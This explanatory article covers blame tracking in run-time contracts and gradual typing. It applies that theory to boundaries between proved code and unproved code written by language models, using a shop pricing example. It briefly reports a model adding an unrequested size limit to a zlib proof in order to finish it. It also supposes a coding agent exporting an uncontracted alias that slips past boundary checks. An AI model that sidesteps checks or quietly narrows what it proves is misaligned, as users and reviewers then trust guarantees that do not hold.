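# Tracing Blame Across Boundaries Between Verified and Unverified AI-Generated Code

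## Verified code, unverified code and the boundary between them

Blame tracking is a technique from programming-language research for finding which part of a program broke an agreement with another part. When a value crosses from one part to the other, a check compares it with the agreement, and a failed check produces a label identifying the side that broke it. Researchers developed the theory for programs that mix typed code, where the language fixes in advance what sort of value a function may take and return, with untyped code, where it does not. Programs now also mix code that has a machine-checked proof with unproven code written by a language model (an AI system trained on text, which can write programs). Applying the theory to these programs is an inference from the typed and untyped case, since it was not designed for proofs or language models.

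These agreements are between components, which can be modules, libraries or single functions. A boundary is any place where one component calls another, passes it a value or shares memory with it.

### What it takes to verify code

Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a component must do. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software, gives the example of a bank where, for any ledger and any account not yet in it, creating the account and then looking up its balance must return zero. An implementation could satisfy this statement and still erase all the other accounts when it opens the new one. Real components need many such statements, and the benchmark has 2,705 for 743 functions.

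A proof shows that the code meets the specification on every input, while tests check only the inputs that somebody tried. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues quantify this gap in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. If a bug affects one input in 10,000 and a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random, the chance that all of them miss the bug is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%. They acknowledge that careful testers do better than random draws on the kinds of bug they expect. Still, the binary search in Java's standard library contained an overflow bug for nearly a decade because no test used an array large enough to trigger it.

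People and models both make mistakes in long proofs, so a proof checker, itself a program, checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows. No one then has to trust the proof's author. Leonardo de Moura, chief architect of Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the core of such a checker should be a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, works differently. It translates each program into logical queries and accepts the program when z3, a large solver, finds that none of them has a counterexample. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that the verdict then depends on both the solver and the translation being correct.

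A proof's trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted. This is usually the proof checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the runtime (support code that runs alongside the program), the operating system and the hardware. How much of this list applies depends on what the proof is about. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about the compiled bytes of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, so it doesn't need to trust the compiler. It still trusts the proof checker, Rocq, and a mathematical model of the processor, memory and devices. The proved random-number samplers in Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms also avoid the Lean compiler, but according to Lean (2026), the custom tool that extracts the running code joins the trusted base in its place. Errors do turn up in such places. A post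 on jmason.ie (2026) describes two bugs around one proved Lean program, both outside what the proofs covered.

### Preconditions, types and contracts

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which the caller must ensure before the call, and a postcondition, which the function must ensure when it returns. If the caller breaks the precondition, the proof no longer applies to that call.

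De Moura's essay describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed buffer returns the original data at every compression level. The theorem requires the data to be smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. No user asked for that limit. De Moura explains that the model, working without guidance, picked a bound that was sufficient to finish the proof. The theorem guarantees nothing for larger files, so every caller who relies on it must check the size of the data.

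Leaving out the postcondition causes the opposite problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced another group's method for generating programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier still proved some properties, such as termination, but it had no general statement of the right answer to prove. A verifier's acceptance is therefore not enough to call code verified. Verified code is code with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification, and the specification matters as much as the proof. Code without such a proof is unverified, however well it works.

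Types are a simpler and more familiar kind of specification. The type "integer" rules out text, and "integer at least 0" also rules out negative numbers. Programmers call the second type more precise because code that receives a value of that type can rely on more.

A contract is a specification at a boundary that the program checks while it runs. A proof covers every possible input before the program starts, but a contract checks only the values that arrive, so one value passing does not guarantee that later ones will. A contract requires nothing from whoever wrote the code on the other side, so it can be used where only one side has a proof. Which side is blamed when a check fails also matters, and contract systems have definite rules for deciding that.

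### Who wrote the code and whether anyone proved it

Whether code is verified does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it. People wrote the xv6 kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, without verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had AI agents write most of the proof text, and they did not inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks them. In Philipp's project, AI generated all the code and proofs, while a human stated what to build and reviewed the specifications.

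How far agents can both write and prove code unaided depends on the size of the program. Ye and colleagues gave agents 43 software repositories with specifications already in place and asked them to write the code and prove that it met the specifications. In August 2026 the strongest agent finished 27 of the 43. It met 87.3% of the individual specifications, but a program with even one unproved specification can still contain the bug that specification would have excluded.

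Most code that models write has no proof. In September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, began as an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in a month. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that the figure does not measure lines of code. It includes only the pull requests that GitHub could tell an agent had started, and GitHub treats it as a minimum. GitHub did not count how many of these changes came with proofs. Very few probably did, because proofs still take so much work. The proof of the xv6 kernel runs to about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, and took 102 days.

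Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic reports that Claude completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. The statement of that theorem had been settled for centuries, but for software somebody first has to work out what to prove, and this step has been slower to automate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications for xv6, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as the text of their paper. As proofs get easier, more code will be verified, probably much more, but code whose purpose nobody has written down precisely will stay unverified.

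Some boundaries are deliberate. A kernel exists to run other people's programs, so the theorem about xv6 allows for a user who starts an unverified program inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. From then until the next power cycle, the theorem doesn't limit what appears on the console, since the program may print anything. The kernel's own guarantees still hold during that time, and the next start-up is again fully specified.

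De Moura says that "integration is where most bugs live", but he gives no count of bugs to support this. He proposes proving each component against a shared specification so that the combination is correct by construction, a remedy in which he has an interest as Lean's chief architect. The remedy needs a proof on both sides of the boundary. Where only one side has a proof, something else has to protect the boundary, and a contract is the obvious candidate.

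### A running example

Suppose an online shop has a verified function that applies a pricing rule to a price:

```
charge(price, rule) = rule(price)

requires:  price ≥ 0
requires:  rule(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ 0
ensures:   the result ≥ 0
```

The proof takes one step. If the price is at least 0, and the rule turns numbers that are at least 0 into numbers that are at least 0, then `rule(price)` is at least 0. The requirement on the rule is harder to check than the one on the price, because the rule is a function and the requirement covers every number it could receive. A contract can't test them all, so it has to check the rule each time `charge` uses it.

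Everything around charge is unverified, and a language model wrote much of it. Four things can go wrong.

- **Case A.** A model wrote the rule as x − 10, a discount of ten. charge calls it with 5 and gets back −5.
- **Case B.** A model wrote the code that calls charge, and that code passes −3 as the price.
- **Case C.** The caller passes a price of 5 and a rule that meets its requirement, but charge, the verified function, passes −5 to the rule.
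- **Case D.** The run is the same as in case A, with the same rule, the same price and the same −5. This time, however, the shop gives refunds. The customer has returned something worth ten and bought something worth five, and the shop owes them the difference. The ban on negative results is itself the mistake.

The rule in case A works at any price of 10 or more, so a test suite that uses ordinary prices would pass. In case B, the error may appear one step late. If the rule halves whatever it receives, the visible symptom is a result of −1.5 from a rule that behaved normally. The proof of `charge` rules out case C as long as the computer runs the code that was proved, but a faulty compiler can produce machine code that behaves differently.

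### Blame, fault and responsibility

No run-time check can distinguish case A from case D, but they need different repairs. Describing the difference requires three terms that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. A failed check assigns blame to the party that broke the contract, assuming the contract is right. Fault is where the defect is, which can be inside the contract. Responsibility lies with the person, organisation or system that answers for the defect.

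In case D the check fails on −5 and blames the rule, even though the rule did exactly what the shop wanted. The fault is in the line that requires results of at least 0. If a programmer or coding agent trusted the blame label and changed the rule so that it never went below zero, the change would break a working refund, and the check would then pass. Responsibility might lie with a manager who asked for the requirement before the shop accepted returns, or with an engineer who copied it from an older system. The values in the failed call are not enough to determine which.

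De Moura writes that with a formal specification, when something breaks, "you know exactly which assumption failed". That is true in case D, where the failed assumption is that results are never negative. But the code that violated the assumption isn't necessarily the code that needs changing, and here an auditor who assumed it was would blame the wrong component.

Formal tools can catch some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit machine-checked proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradict one another, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. The shop's ban would pass this audit because it is consistent and many rules satisfy it, even though it is wrong about the business. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot ensure that a specification is semantically correct.

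Philipp's project comes closest to assigning responsibility in advance. The agents that write the code cannot edit a specification once reviewers have approved it. If they find it unworkable, they can only report a conflict and provide evidence for it. Philipp acknowledges the limit of this arrangement: "A wrong specification can be frozen." A human checks whether each specification captures what people meant, but no human reviews the generated code or the proofs. Had the shop worked this way, case D would be traced to the person who approved the ban, even though the label on the failed check named a rule that this person may never have read.

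## How a contract system decides which side to blame

The basic rule for choosing a label comes from design by contract, a style of programming that Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel language, based on the way businesses deal with each other. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, gives the example of a courier in Paris. The client supplies a package of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. A client who hands over a 6 kg package has no claim if it arrives late, because the courier's obligation covers only packages within the limit.

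In software, the caller is the client and the called code is the supplier. A broken precondition therefore means the caller has a bug, and a broken postcondition means the called code does. Meyer used this division to argue against defensive programming, the textbook advice to check everything everywhere in case another component did not. He wanted each condition to appear either in the precondition or in an ordinary test inside the called code, but never in both, so that exactly one side is responsible for it.

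If the shop's `charge` function receives a price of −3, the caller is to blame for breaking the precondition. This doesn't settle who is to blame for a bad pricing rule, because a contract can check the rule only when `charge` uses it.

### Checks that travel with a function

Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, presented the first contract checker for languages in which programs pass functions around as values. They start from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every function, whether all its results will satisfy a given condition. Adding a check at each place where `charge` calls the rule is not enough either, because a function that receives another function can also pass it on to other code or store it for later.

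A contract system delays checking a function until the function is called. When a function crosses the boundary, the system puts it inside a wrapper that goes wherever the function goes and checks each argument on the way in and each result on the way out. The system detects a violation at the first call that breaks the contract, and can then report the value that broke it. If no such call happens, the system reports nothing, even if the function is wrong.

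Findler and Felleisen worked on DrScheme, a programming environment whose plug-ins can add panels to the preferences window. A plug-in registers a function that builds its panel, and DrScheme stores the function until a user opens the window. The contract requires the new panel to come first among the panels in its parent window. A plug-in that breaks this rule fails long after the registering call has finished, so the system has to record the parties to the contract. Without wrappers, programmers would have to add the check by hand everywhere a stored function runs, and they may not have the source code for some of those places.

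### Two labels and a swap

Each check carries a contract and two labels. The first, the positive label, names the party that supplied the value. The second, the negative label, names the party that uses it. If `N` stands for the condition "at least 0", and `A → B` for the contract of a function that takes values satisfying `A` and returns values satisfying `B`, the system needs only two rules:

```
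Plain value:
  check(N, p, n) v    becomes   v          if v ≥ 0
                                blame p    otherwise

Function:
  (check(A → B, p, n) f) x
                      becomes   check(B, p, n) ( f ( check(A, n, p) x ) )
```

In the second rule, the check on the result keeps its labels in order because `f` produced the result. The check on the argument reverses them because the argument came from the code that called `f`, so the caller gets the blame if the argument is bad.

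When contracts nest, the labels swap more than once. Findler and Felleisen's even-odd rule is a shortcut that uses the number of arrows with the condition somewhere on their left. If that number is even, blame for breaking the condition falls on the function that has the contract, and if it is odd, on the function's caller. Their model gives every function one argument, but the rule also works for each argument of a two-argument function such as `charge`, whose contract is `(N, N → N) → N`. The unverified component, `shop`, contains both the calling code and the pricing rule.

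| Condition | Arrows with it on their left | Label if it fails | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is at least 0 | 1 | `shop` | B |
| The rule's result is at least 0 | 1 | `shop` | A |
| The number `charge` passes to the rule is at least 0 | 2 | `charge` | C |
| The result of `charge` is at least 0 | 0 | `charge` | none |

### The three cases, one step at a time

In case A, the rule subtracts 10 and the price is 5. Each line below follows from the one before it.

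```
   (check((N, N→N) → N, charge, shop) charge) (5, rule)

1. check(N, charge, shop) ( charge( check(N, shop, charge) 5,
                                    check(N→N, shop, charge) rule ) )

2. check(N, charge, shop) ( charge( 5, check(N→N, shop, charge) rule ) )

3. check(N, charge, shop) ( (check(N→N, shop, charge) rule) 5 )

4. check(N, charge, shop) ( check(N, shop, charge)
                              ( rule( check(N, charge, shop) 5 ) ) )

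5. check(N, charge, shop) ( check(N, shop, charge) ( rule(5) ) )

6. check(N, charge, shop) ( check(N, shop, charge) (−5) )

7. blame shop
```

Step 1 applies the function rule and swaps the labels on both arguments. The price passes its check in step 2, and step 3 runs the body of `charge`, which applies the pricing rule to the price. Step 4 applies the function rule again, to the wrapped pricing rule, and swaps the labels back for its argument. The 5 passes and the pricing rule returns −5. The innermost check on −5 has `shop` as its first label, so it blames `shop`. The outermost check would also fail on −5 and blame `charge`, but the program has already stopped.

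In case B, the caller passes −3 together with a rule that halves whatever it receives:

```
   (check((N, N→N) → N, charge, shop) charge) (−3, halve)

1. check(N, charge, shop) ( charge( check(N, shop, charge) (−3),
                                    check(N→N, shop, charge) halve ) )

2. blame shop
```

The program stops before the body of `charge` runs, so the −1.5 never appears. The label is the same as in case A, but the error report also includes the failed condition and the value, so a programmer can tell a bad price from a bad rule even though both are in `shop`.

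In case C, the inputs are fine, but the machine code for `charge` passes −5 to the rule instead of 5. The first two steps go as in case A, and then:

```
3. check(N, charge, shop) ( (check(N→N, shop, charge) halve) (−5) )

4. check(N, charge, shop) ( check(N, shop, charge)
                              ( halve( check(N, charge, shop) (−5) ) ) )

5. blame charge
```

The labels have swapped twice, so `charge` comes first in the check on the number going into the rule. The contract system has no information about proofs and treats verified and unverified code the same way. To someone who knows about the proof, this label suggests a fault in the trusted base, such as in the compiler.

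In case A, the contract system blames `shop` because `shop` supplied the rule. The blame would be narrower if the shop moved the rule into a separate module, `discount`, and put the contract `N → N` on the exported rule. The rule would then reach `charge` inside two wrappers. The inner one, labeled `discount` and `shop`, would check the −5 first and blame `discount`. The precision of blame thus depends on how many boundaries have contracts. Wadler and Findler (2009), in *Well-typed programs can't be blamed*, give each cast (a run-time conversion between types that can fail) a single label and express the same swap by negating the label for arguments.

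### When the contract itself misuses a value

A condition such as "at least 0" is weak, because a square-root function could satisfy it by returning 7 for every input. Findler and Felleisen therefore also allow dependent contracts, in which the postcondition can mention the argument. Their example requires the square of the result to be within 0.01 of the input. Specifications that people prove often relate output to input this way, so contracts derived from them will often be dependent.

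The difficulty comes when the argument is a function, because the postcondition can then call it. Suppose the shop's owner doesn't want a dearer item ever to cost less than one priced a unit lower, and a programmer adds a line to the contract on `charge`:

```
ensures:  the result ≥ rule(price − 1)
```

If a customer takes a free item with the halving rule, the price is 0 and `charge` correctly returns 0. The postcondition then calls the rule with −1, although the contract only requires the rule to handle numbers that are at least 0. Neither `charge` nor its caller made that call, so the mistake is in the contract itself.

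The three contract system designs below differ only in which copy of the rule they give the postcondition. In all three, the body of `charge` receives the rule in its usual wrapper.

```
lax      rule
picky    check(N→N, shop, charge) rule
indy     check(N→N, shop, contract) rule
```

Findler and Felleisen's original system was lax: it did not check the contract's own code. Here the postcondition computes −0.5, finds that 0 is larger, and lets the call through. A rule that could not handle negative numbers might have crashed instead, with no blame label. In 2006, Blume and McAllester proposed the picky alternative, which puts the postcondition's copy in the same wrapper that `charge` receives. The check then catches the −1, but it blames `charge`, which never passed −1 to anything. If `charge` is verified, a programmer who trusts this label will look for the bug in the only verified component.

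*Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011) introduced the third design, indy, which treats the contract as an independent party with its own label. The paper's first test program has the same structure as the shop's. A function calls its argument, itself a function, with 42, which is allowed, but the postcondition calls that argument with 0, which is not. Lax lets the program return 42, picky blames the function, and indy blames the contract. In the second program, picky blames the caller for the same kind of mistake. Picky and indy always detect violations in the same programs and differ only in which party they blame.

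Judging the labels requires a standard that doesn't depend on the checks, so the model in the 2011 paper records which component owns each value and which parties must satisfy each condition in the contract. A contract system is blame correct if, at every check, the party the check would blame owns the value and is among those that must satisfy the condition. Informally, a system should blame a party only if that party controls the flow of the value into the failed check.

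Dimoulas and colleagues proved that lax and indy are blame correct and that picky is not. Their counterexample for picky is a contract that calls two functions, one supplied by each side. Picky puts the caller's label on the check of the first call and the other side's label on the check of the second. The first label is right only if the contract's code belongs to the caller, and in that case the second is wrong. The proof shows that at least one of the labels is wrong no matter which party the contract's code is assigned to.

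Racket, which grew out of the Scheme system Findler and Felleisen used, adopted a variant of indy in which the contract counts as part of the module that exports the function. This makes some of its checks look redundant. In a mailing-list thread titled *->i applies contract projections multiple times?*, a user asked why Racket applies an argument's contract twice when both copies blame the same module. The variant is reasonable when one programmer writes both the module and its contract. It suits a verified component less well if someone else adds a run-time contract later, because the system would then blame the verified module for a mistake in that contract. A separate label for the contract avoids this but does not help with case D, where the contract specifies the wrong thing.

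### Complete monitoring

Lax satisfies blame correctness partly because it skips the checks that picky gets wrong. A system that ignored contracts completely would also satisfy it, since it would never blame anyone. *Complete Monitors for Behavioral Contracts* (Dimoulas, Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen, 2012) therefore proposes a stronger property, complete monitoring. Every value that crosses a boundary must go through the contract system, and the system may blame a party only for a value that party supplied and a condition it had to satisfy.

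In the formal model, a component can compute only with values that it owns. A number changes owner when it passes its check, while a function from another component stays in its wrapper. If a value crosses between components without going through the contract system, the program reaches an operation that mixes owners and cannot take another step. A contract system is a complete monitor if this never happens to any well-formed program, so that every such program finishes, runs forever or stops with a contract error that blames the right party. Indy is a complete monitor. Lax is not, because the function enters the postcondition without a wrapper, and picky is not, because the wrapper has the wrong label.

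The 2012 paper extends the result to storage that two components share and can both change. A contract on that storage must hold at every read and write. Values move in opposite directions on reads and writes, so the labels swap on writes, and both parties must keep to the whole contract. *Blame-Correct Support for Receiver Properties in Recursively-Structured Actor Contracts* (Vandenbogaerde, Stiévenart and De Roover) applies blame-correct contracts to programs whose components run concurrently and communicate by sending messages.

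Complete monitoring doesn't guarantee that the contracts are any good, since a contract that accepts every value is enough to satisfy it. It also doesn't require the system to attach the right part of a contract to each value or to run the contract's test. Dimoulas and colleagues regard both as easy to confirm separately, and in their model the first follows from the type system.

### How a missed crossing shifts the blame

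The cost of an incomplete monitor is easy to see in the shop. Suppose the contract on `charge` checks the price and the final result, but a programmer leaves out the condition on the rule. Case A now ends like this:

```
check(N, charge, shop) ( rule(5) )
check(N, charge, shop) (−5)
blame charge
```

The blame has moved from the unverified component to the verified one, although neither the rule nor `charge` has changed. Leaving out the check on the price has a similar effect in case B. `charge` receives the −3 and correctly passes it to the rule, and the check on the rule's argument blames `charge`. In both cases the proof of `charge` is still correct, because it covers only calls that meet both preconditions. The checks at the boundary of a verified component should therefore include all of its preconditions, as otherwise the component can be blamed for its callers' mistakes.

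Programmers can overlook boundary crossings. Dimoulas, New and colleagues (2016) point out in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Contracts Be Misunderstood* that Racket attaches a contract to a name rather than to the function. If a module exports a function under one name with a contract and under another without one, code that uses the second name avoids the checks. A coding agent could cause this by exporting an alias without a contract, even if it leaves the function and the original contract unchanged.

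Missed crossings also occur in languages that mix typed and untyped code, sometimes by design, because checks take time. *Complete Monitors for Gradual Types* (Greenman, Felleisen and Dimoulas, 2019) extends complete monitoring to these languages. Greenman et al. found that a system with this property can easily pinpoint a conflict between a type and a value. For systems without it, they provide a reference for judging the quality of the blame. Type soundness, the usual guarantee for typed languages, is too weak to distinguish systems that have the property from those that don't, as Greenman (2019) explains in a summary with the same title.

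### Labels name components

Findler and Felleisen's model treats each definition as if a different programmer had written it. They considered this too fine-grained for real use, and DrScheme blames modules instead. In the 2012 model, too, labels stand for component names or places in the source code. *An Investigation of the Pragmatics of Debugging with Contracts and Gradual Types* (Lazarek, 2024) gives an example in which 101 fails the postcondition 0 < result ≤ 100 and the report blames `f`. The report includes the value, the condition and one component, but not who wrote `f` or whether it was a person or a language model.

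Eiffel Software's tutorial for Meyer's language also distinguishes the faulty code from its author. When a precondition is broken, it describes the culprit as "some other software element" and mentions that element's careless author separately. In a message that Sperber (2006), in *[Formal] blame assignment for contract violations* quotes, Findler likewise says that the parties to a contract are typically modules or components, and that correct blame matters because it narrows the search for the bug.

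Which component gets blamed depends on where the programmer attached the contract, and the result can surprise people. In *Werid contract violation blame erros* (2021), a Racket user defined a function in one file with a contract requiring true or false as its argument, then called it with 3 from a second file. The error report blamed the first file. The user had attached the contract to the definition, which puts the boundary between the function and the rest of its own module, so Racket treated that module as the caller. Findler suggested attaching the contract where the module exports the function, which makes the importing module the other party. Racket also adds the words "assuming the contract is correct" to the line that assigns blame.

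## What the blame theorem proves about the better-checked side

The labels in the previous section appeared only after someone called `charge` with a bad price or a bad rule and a check failed. Wadler and Findler showed in 2009 that some of the blame can be worked out before the program runs. If the two sides of a boundary give the same value types of different precision, and a check between them fails, the label identifies the side with the less precise type. The title of their paper, "Well-typed programs can't be blamed", is also the slogan for this result.

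Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen in 2006, and Matthews and Findler in 2007, had already proved the theorem for typed code running alongside untyped code. Wadler (2015), in *A complement to blame*, explains that the 2009 version has a simpler proof and also covers more precise types, those that carry a condition such as "integer at least 0". Specifications consist largely of such conditions, so this is the part of the theory closest to verified code. The theorem is still about types, though, and applying it to proofs takes a further argument.

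### Casts and the dynamic type

Wadler and Findler's blame calculus is a tiny programming language with little beyond constants, functions and casts. Every expression has exactly one type. Untyped code has the dynamic type `Dyn`, whose values carry a tag recording what they are, such as an integer or a function. Subset types are more precise and add a condition to a basic type. For example, `{x : Int | x ≥ 0}` expresses the condition `N` from the shop's contract as a type.

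Values change type only through casts, and the programmer writes every cast out. In the notation that Wadler later adopted, `v : A ⇒p B` converts `v` from type `A` to type `B` under the label `p`:

```
 5 : Int ⇒p N      becomes   5
−5 : Int ⇒p N      becomes   blame p

(f : A → B ⇒p A' → B') x
                   becomes   (f (x : A' ⇒¬p A)) : B ⇒p B'
```

A cast from `Dyn` also blames `p` if the tag doesn't fit the new type. The function rule works like the one in contract systems, but it uses a label `p` and its negation `¬p` instead of swapping two labels. Blame on `p`, called positive blame, means that the value inside the cast broke the agreement. Blame on `¬p`, called negative blame, means that the surrounding code broke it, for example by passing a bad argument.

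Some related systems never negate the label. Gronski and Flanagan chose this for their casts in 2007, arguing that it loses no expressive power. Wadler objects that a failure then looks the same whether the arguments or the results were bad, which discards information useful for debugging. The theorem also can't be stated without negation, because it is about which of the two labels can appear.

### Four relations between types

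Which label a cast can produce depends on its two types. Wadler and Findler define four relations that describe the possibilities.

| Relation | What it means for a cast from `A` to `B` |
|---|---|
| Ordinary subtyping, `A <: B` | The cast never produces blame |
| Positive subtyping, `A <:+ B` | The cast never blames the value inside it |
| Negative subtyping, `A <:- B` | The cast never blames the surrounding code |
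| Naive subtyping, `A <:n B` | `A` is at least as precise as `B` |

For numbers this is simple. A cast from `N` to `Int` always succeeds. A cast from `Int` to `N` can fail, but only with positive blame, since the surrounding code supplies nothing to a plain number. So `Int <:- N` holds and `Int <:+ N` does not. A cast to `Dyn` never produces positive blame, and a cast from `Dyn` never produces negative blame. Function types follow these rules:

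```
A → B  <:   A' → B'    if   A' <:  A    and   B <:  B'
A → B  <:+  A' → B'    if   A' <:- A    and   B <:+ B'
A → B  <:-  A' → B'    if   A' <:+ A    and   B <:- B'
A → B  <:n  A' → B'    if   A  <:n A'   and   B <:n B'
```

In the first three rules, the argument types switch sides because the caller supplies the argument. The blame label flips at the same point, so the positive and negative relations refer to each other. Naive subtyping keeps the arguments in order, so `N → N` is more precise than `Int → Int`. Programs can't safely use an `N → N` function wherever they expect an `Int → Int` function, since it may not handle −5. Eiffel's type system allowed this kind of substitution and is unsound as a result. Wadler and Findler use naive subtyping only to compare precision, and rely on casts for checking.

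Two results connect the four relations:

```
A <:  B   exactly when   A <:+ B  and  A <:- B
A <:n B   exactly when   A <:+ B  and  B <:- A
```

Wadler calls the pair the Tangram Lemma. The two lines differ only in the order of `A` and `B` in the last relation, and the blame theorem follows from that reversal. If `A` is more precise than `B`, a cast from `A` to `B` cannot blame the value, and a cast from `B` to `A` cannot blame the surrounding code. In both cases, the side that cannot be blamed is the one with type `A`. The theorem assumes that no other cast in the program uses the same label.

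The result for ordinary subtyping is stronger because it rules out all blame, but Wadler considers it much less useful. For example, a cast from `Int → N` to `N → Int` never fails, but hardly anybody needs it. Casts between more and less precise versions of the same type are common.

### The casts around `charge`

The verified function `charge` has the type `(N, N → N) → N`. Suppose the rest of the shop works with plain integers. The boundary is then one cast, with `p` standing for `charge` and `¬p` for the shop:

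```
charge : (N, N → N) → N  ⇒p  (Int, Int → Int) → Int
```

The calculus gives each function one argument, but `charge` can take its two arguments one after the other, and the relations come out the same. To show that the cast never blames `charge`, the first type has to be a positive subtype of the second:

```
price     Int       <:-  N         holds
rule      Int → Int <:-  N → N     holds, since N <:+ Int and Int <:- N
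result    N         <:+  Int       holds
```

So this cast cannot blame `charge`, whatever the shop passes in, and we can conclude this without running the program or reading the rules that the model wrote. The cast can still blame the shop, as in cases A (the bad discount rule) and B (the negative price). If the shop's code were untyped, the second type would be `Dyn`, and it would follow immediately that the cast cannot blame `charge`, because every type is a positive subtype of `Dyn`.

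Two of the four conditions in the previous section's contract carried the label `charge`, one on the number that `charge` passes to the rule and one on its final result. In the calculus, both become casts from `N` to `Int`, which check nothing. A language designer could therefore leave out both checks, and that would be correct for the program as written.

Case C shows what can happen without these checks. There the compiled code passes −5 to the rule, although the source code does not. Without a check on the input, a rule that halves its input returns a negative number, the check on its result fails, and the label names the shop, so a compiler bug looks like a mistake in the unverified rule. The theorem does not cover this case because it describes the calculus, in which a value of type `N` is never negative, and the compiled code violates that assumption.

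### The proof and a gap in it

The proof follows the program one step at a time. A program is safe for the label `p` if every cast labeled `p` goes from a type to one that it is a positive subtype of, every cast labeled `¬p` does the same for negative subtyping, and every condition that is being tested under `p` will turn out true. Wadler and Findler then prove two things:

- **Preservation.** If a program is safe for `p` and takes a step, the new program is also safe for `p`.
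- **Progress.** A program that is safe for `p` never goes to `blame p` in its next step.

Together these mean that a program that starts out safe for `p` never ends in `blame p`, however long it runs.

The progress proof has two cases because only two rules of the calculus produce blame. One applies when the tag on a `Dyn` value doesn't fit the target type. A safe program never triggers that rule with label `p`, because `Dyn` is a positive subtype only of itself and every tag fits `Dyn`. The other applies when a condition turns out false, and the definition of safety excludes that case.

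The important case for preservation is the function rule. A cast under `p` from `A → B` to `A' → B'` splits into a cast from `A'` to `A` under `¬p` and a cast from `B` to `B'` under `p`. For the new program to be safe, `A' <:- A` and `B <:+ B'` must hold, which are exactly the conditions for `A → B` to be a positive subtype of `A' → B'`. Because the definitions fit the proof so closely, not everybody was impressed. Wadler quotes the researcher Michael Greenberg calling blame safety "a trivial syntactic property" once one translates casts into a different form.

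*λdB*, by Zalewski, McKinna, Wadler and colleagues (2020), gives a counterexample to preservation. Let `Pos` be the type of integers greater than 0, and take a 2 that has already passed the check for `Pos`. Casting it from `Pos` to `N` can't fail, so the program is safe. The calculus's next step discards the record that 2 passed the earlier check, which leaves a cast of 2 from `Int` to `N`. `Int` is not a positive subtype of `N`, so the new program is not safe by the definition, even though 2 passes the check for `N`.

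The example breaks a step in the proof but doesn't produce a wrong label. It needs a cast from one subset type to another, but every cast around `charge` has plain integers on one side, so this problem doesn't affect the part of the theorem that the shop relies on.

Zalewski and colleagues repair the proof by adding the value to the relation. `Int` is not a subtype of `N`, but 2, taken as an `Int`, is acceptable as an `N`. They call this subtyping with a witness and extend it to expressions that contain variables. The extended relation holds if, for all permitted values of the variables, any value the expression returns passes the cast without blame. They describe the work as preliminary and label many results conjectures, because they have not written out the proofs in detail.

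### Null values in Java and Scala

A version of the theorem without conditions is better supported, because a proof checker has accepted it. It concerns null, a marker meaning "no object". In Java, any variable that refers to an object can hold null, and code that uses null as though it were an object crashes. Scala programs can call Java code and be called from it, and Scala has an optional mode in which a type must state whether it allows null. *Blame for Null* (Nieto, Rapoport and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Scala function `len` that returns the length of a string. A Java method calls `len` with null, which Java's compiler permits, and the program crashes on the Scala line that reads the length. This resembles case B, because the caller breaks the condition and the error appears inside the function it called.

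Nieto and colleagues model the two languages as two halves of one calculus. In the implicit half, every type allows null, as in Java. In the explicit half, types record whether null is allowed, as in Scala. When one half imports code from the other, the calculus inserts a cast. They prove that a cast on implicit code entering the explicit half can blame only the value, and that a cast on explicit code entering the implicit half can blame only the surroundings. In both directions the blame falls on the implicit half. The theorem doesn't cover casts that programmers write within the implicit half, which can still fail. The proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq, accepted all the results. Of the development's 4,657 lines, the team wrote 1,423 lines of proofs by hand and took the rest from libraries or generated it with tools.

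Lhoták and Wadler (2025), in *A simple blame calculus for explicit nulls*, reached the same conclusion with one kind of function type instead of three and a standard proof that uses the Tangram Lemma. Coq accepted this version too. The new calculus lets code from one language refer to variables defined in the other, which the earlier calculus did not allow.

Both calculi have functions but no classes or objects, so applying their results to real Java and Scala is an analogy. Lhoták and Wadler warn that a full language can violate properties proved for its core. They give the example of Featherweight Java, a small model of Java whose type system was proved sound. The model left out null values, which were later found to undermine the soundness of the full language. According to Nieto and colleagues, most languages with explicit nulls treat an imported Java string as never null, for convenience.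 As a result, a programmer may see only a crash on the Scala line, with no label pointing to Java.

### When the prover returns "true"

Nieto and colleagues' theorem also covers casts inside the explicit half, and none of those can fail. The type checker accepts such a cast only if it goes from a type to one of its supertypes, so it has settled the question before the program runs. Wadler and Findler's type checker makes no such attempt for conditions. Suppose the shop adds a handling fee of 2 to every price. Addition returns an `Int`, and `charge` has promised an `N`, so the calculus requires a cast in the function's body:

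```
charge(price, rule)  =  (rule(price) + 2) : Int ⇒q N
```

This cast has its own label, `q`, so the result about `p` does not cover it. If the cast failed, the blame would fall on code inside `charge`. It won't fail, because the rule returns at least 0 and adding 2 keeps the total at or above 0, but the calculus can't use that reasoning.

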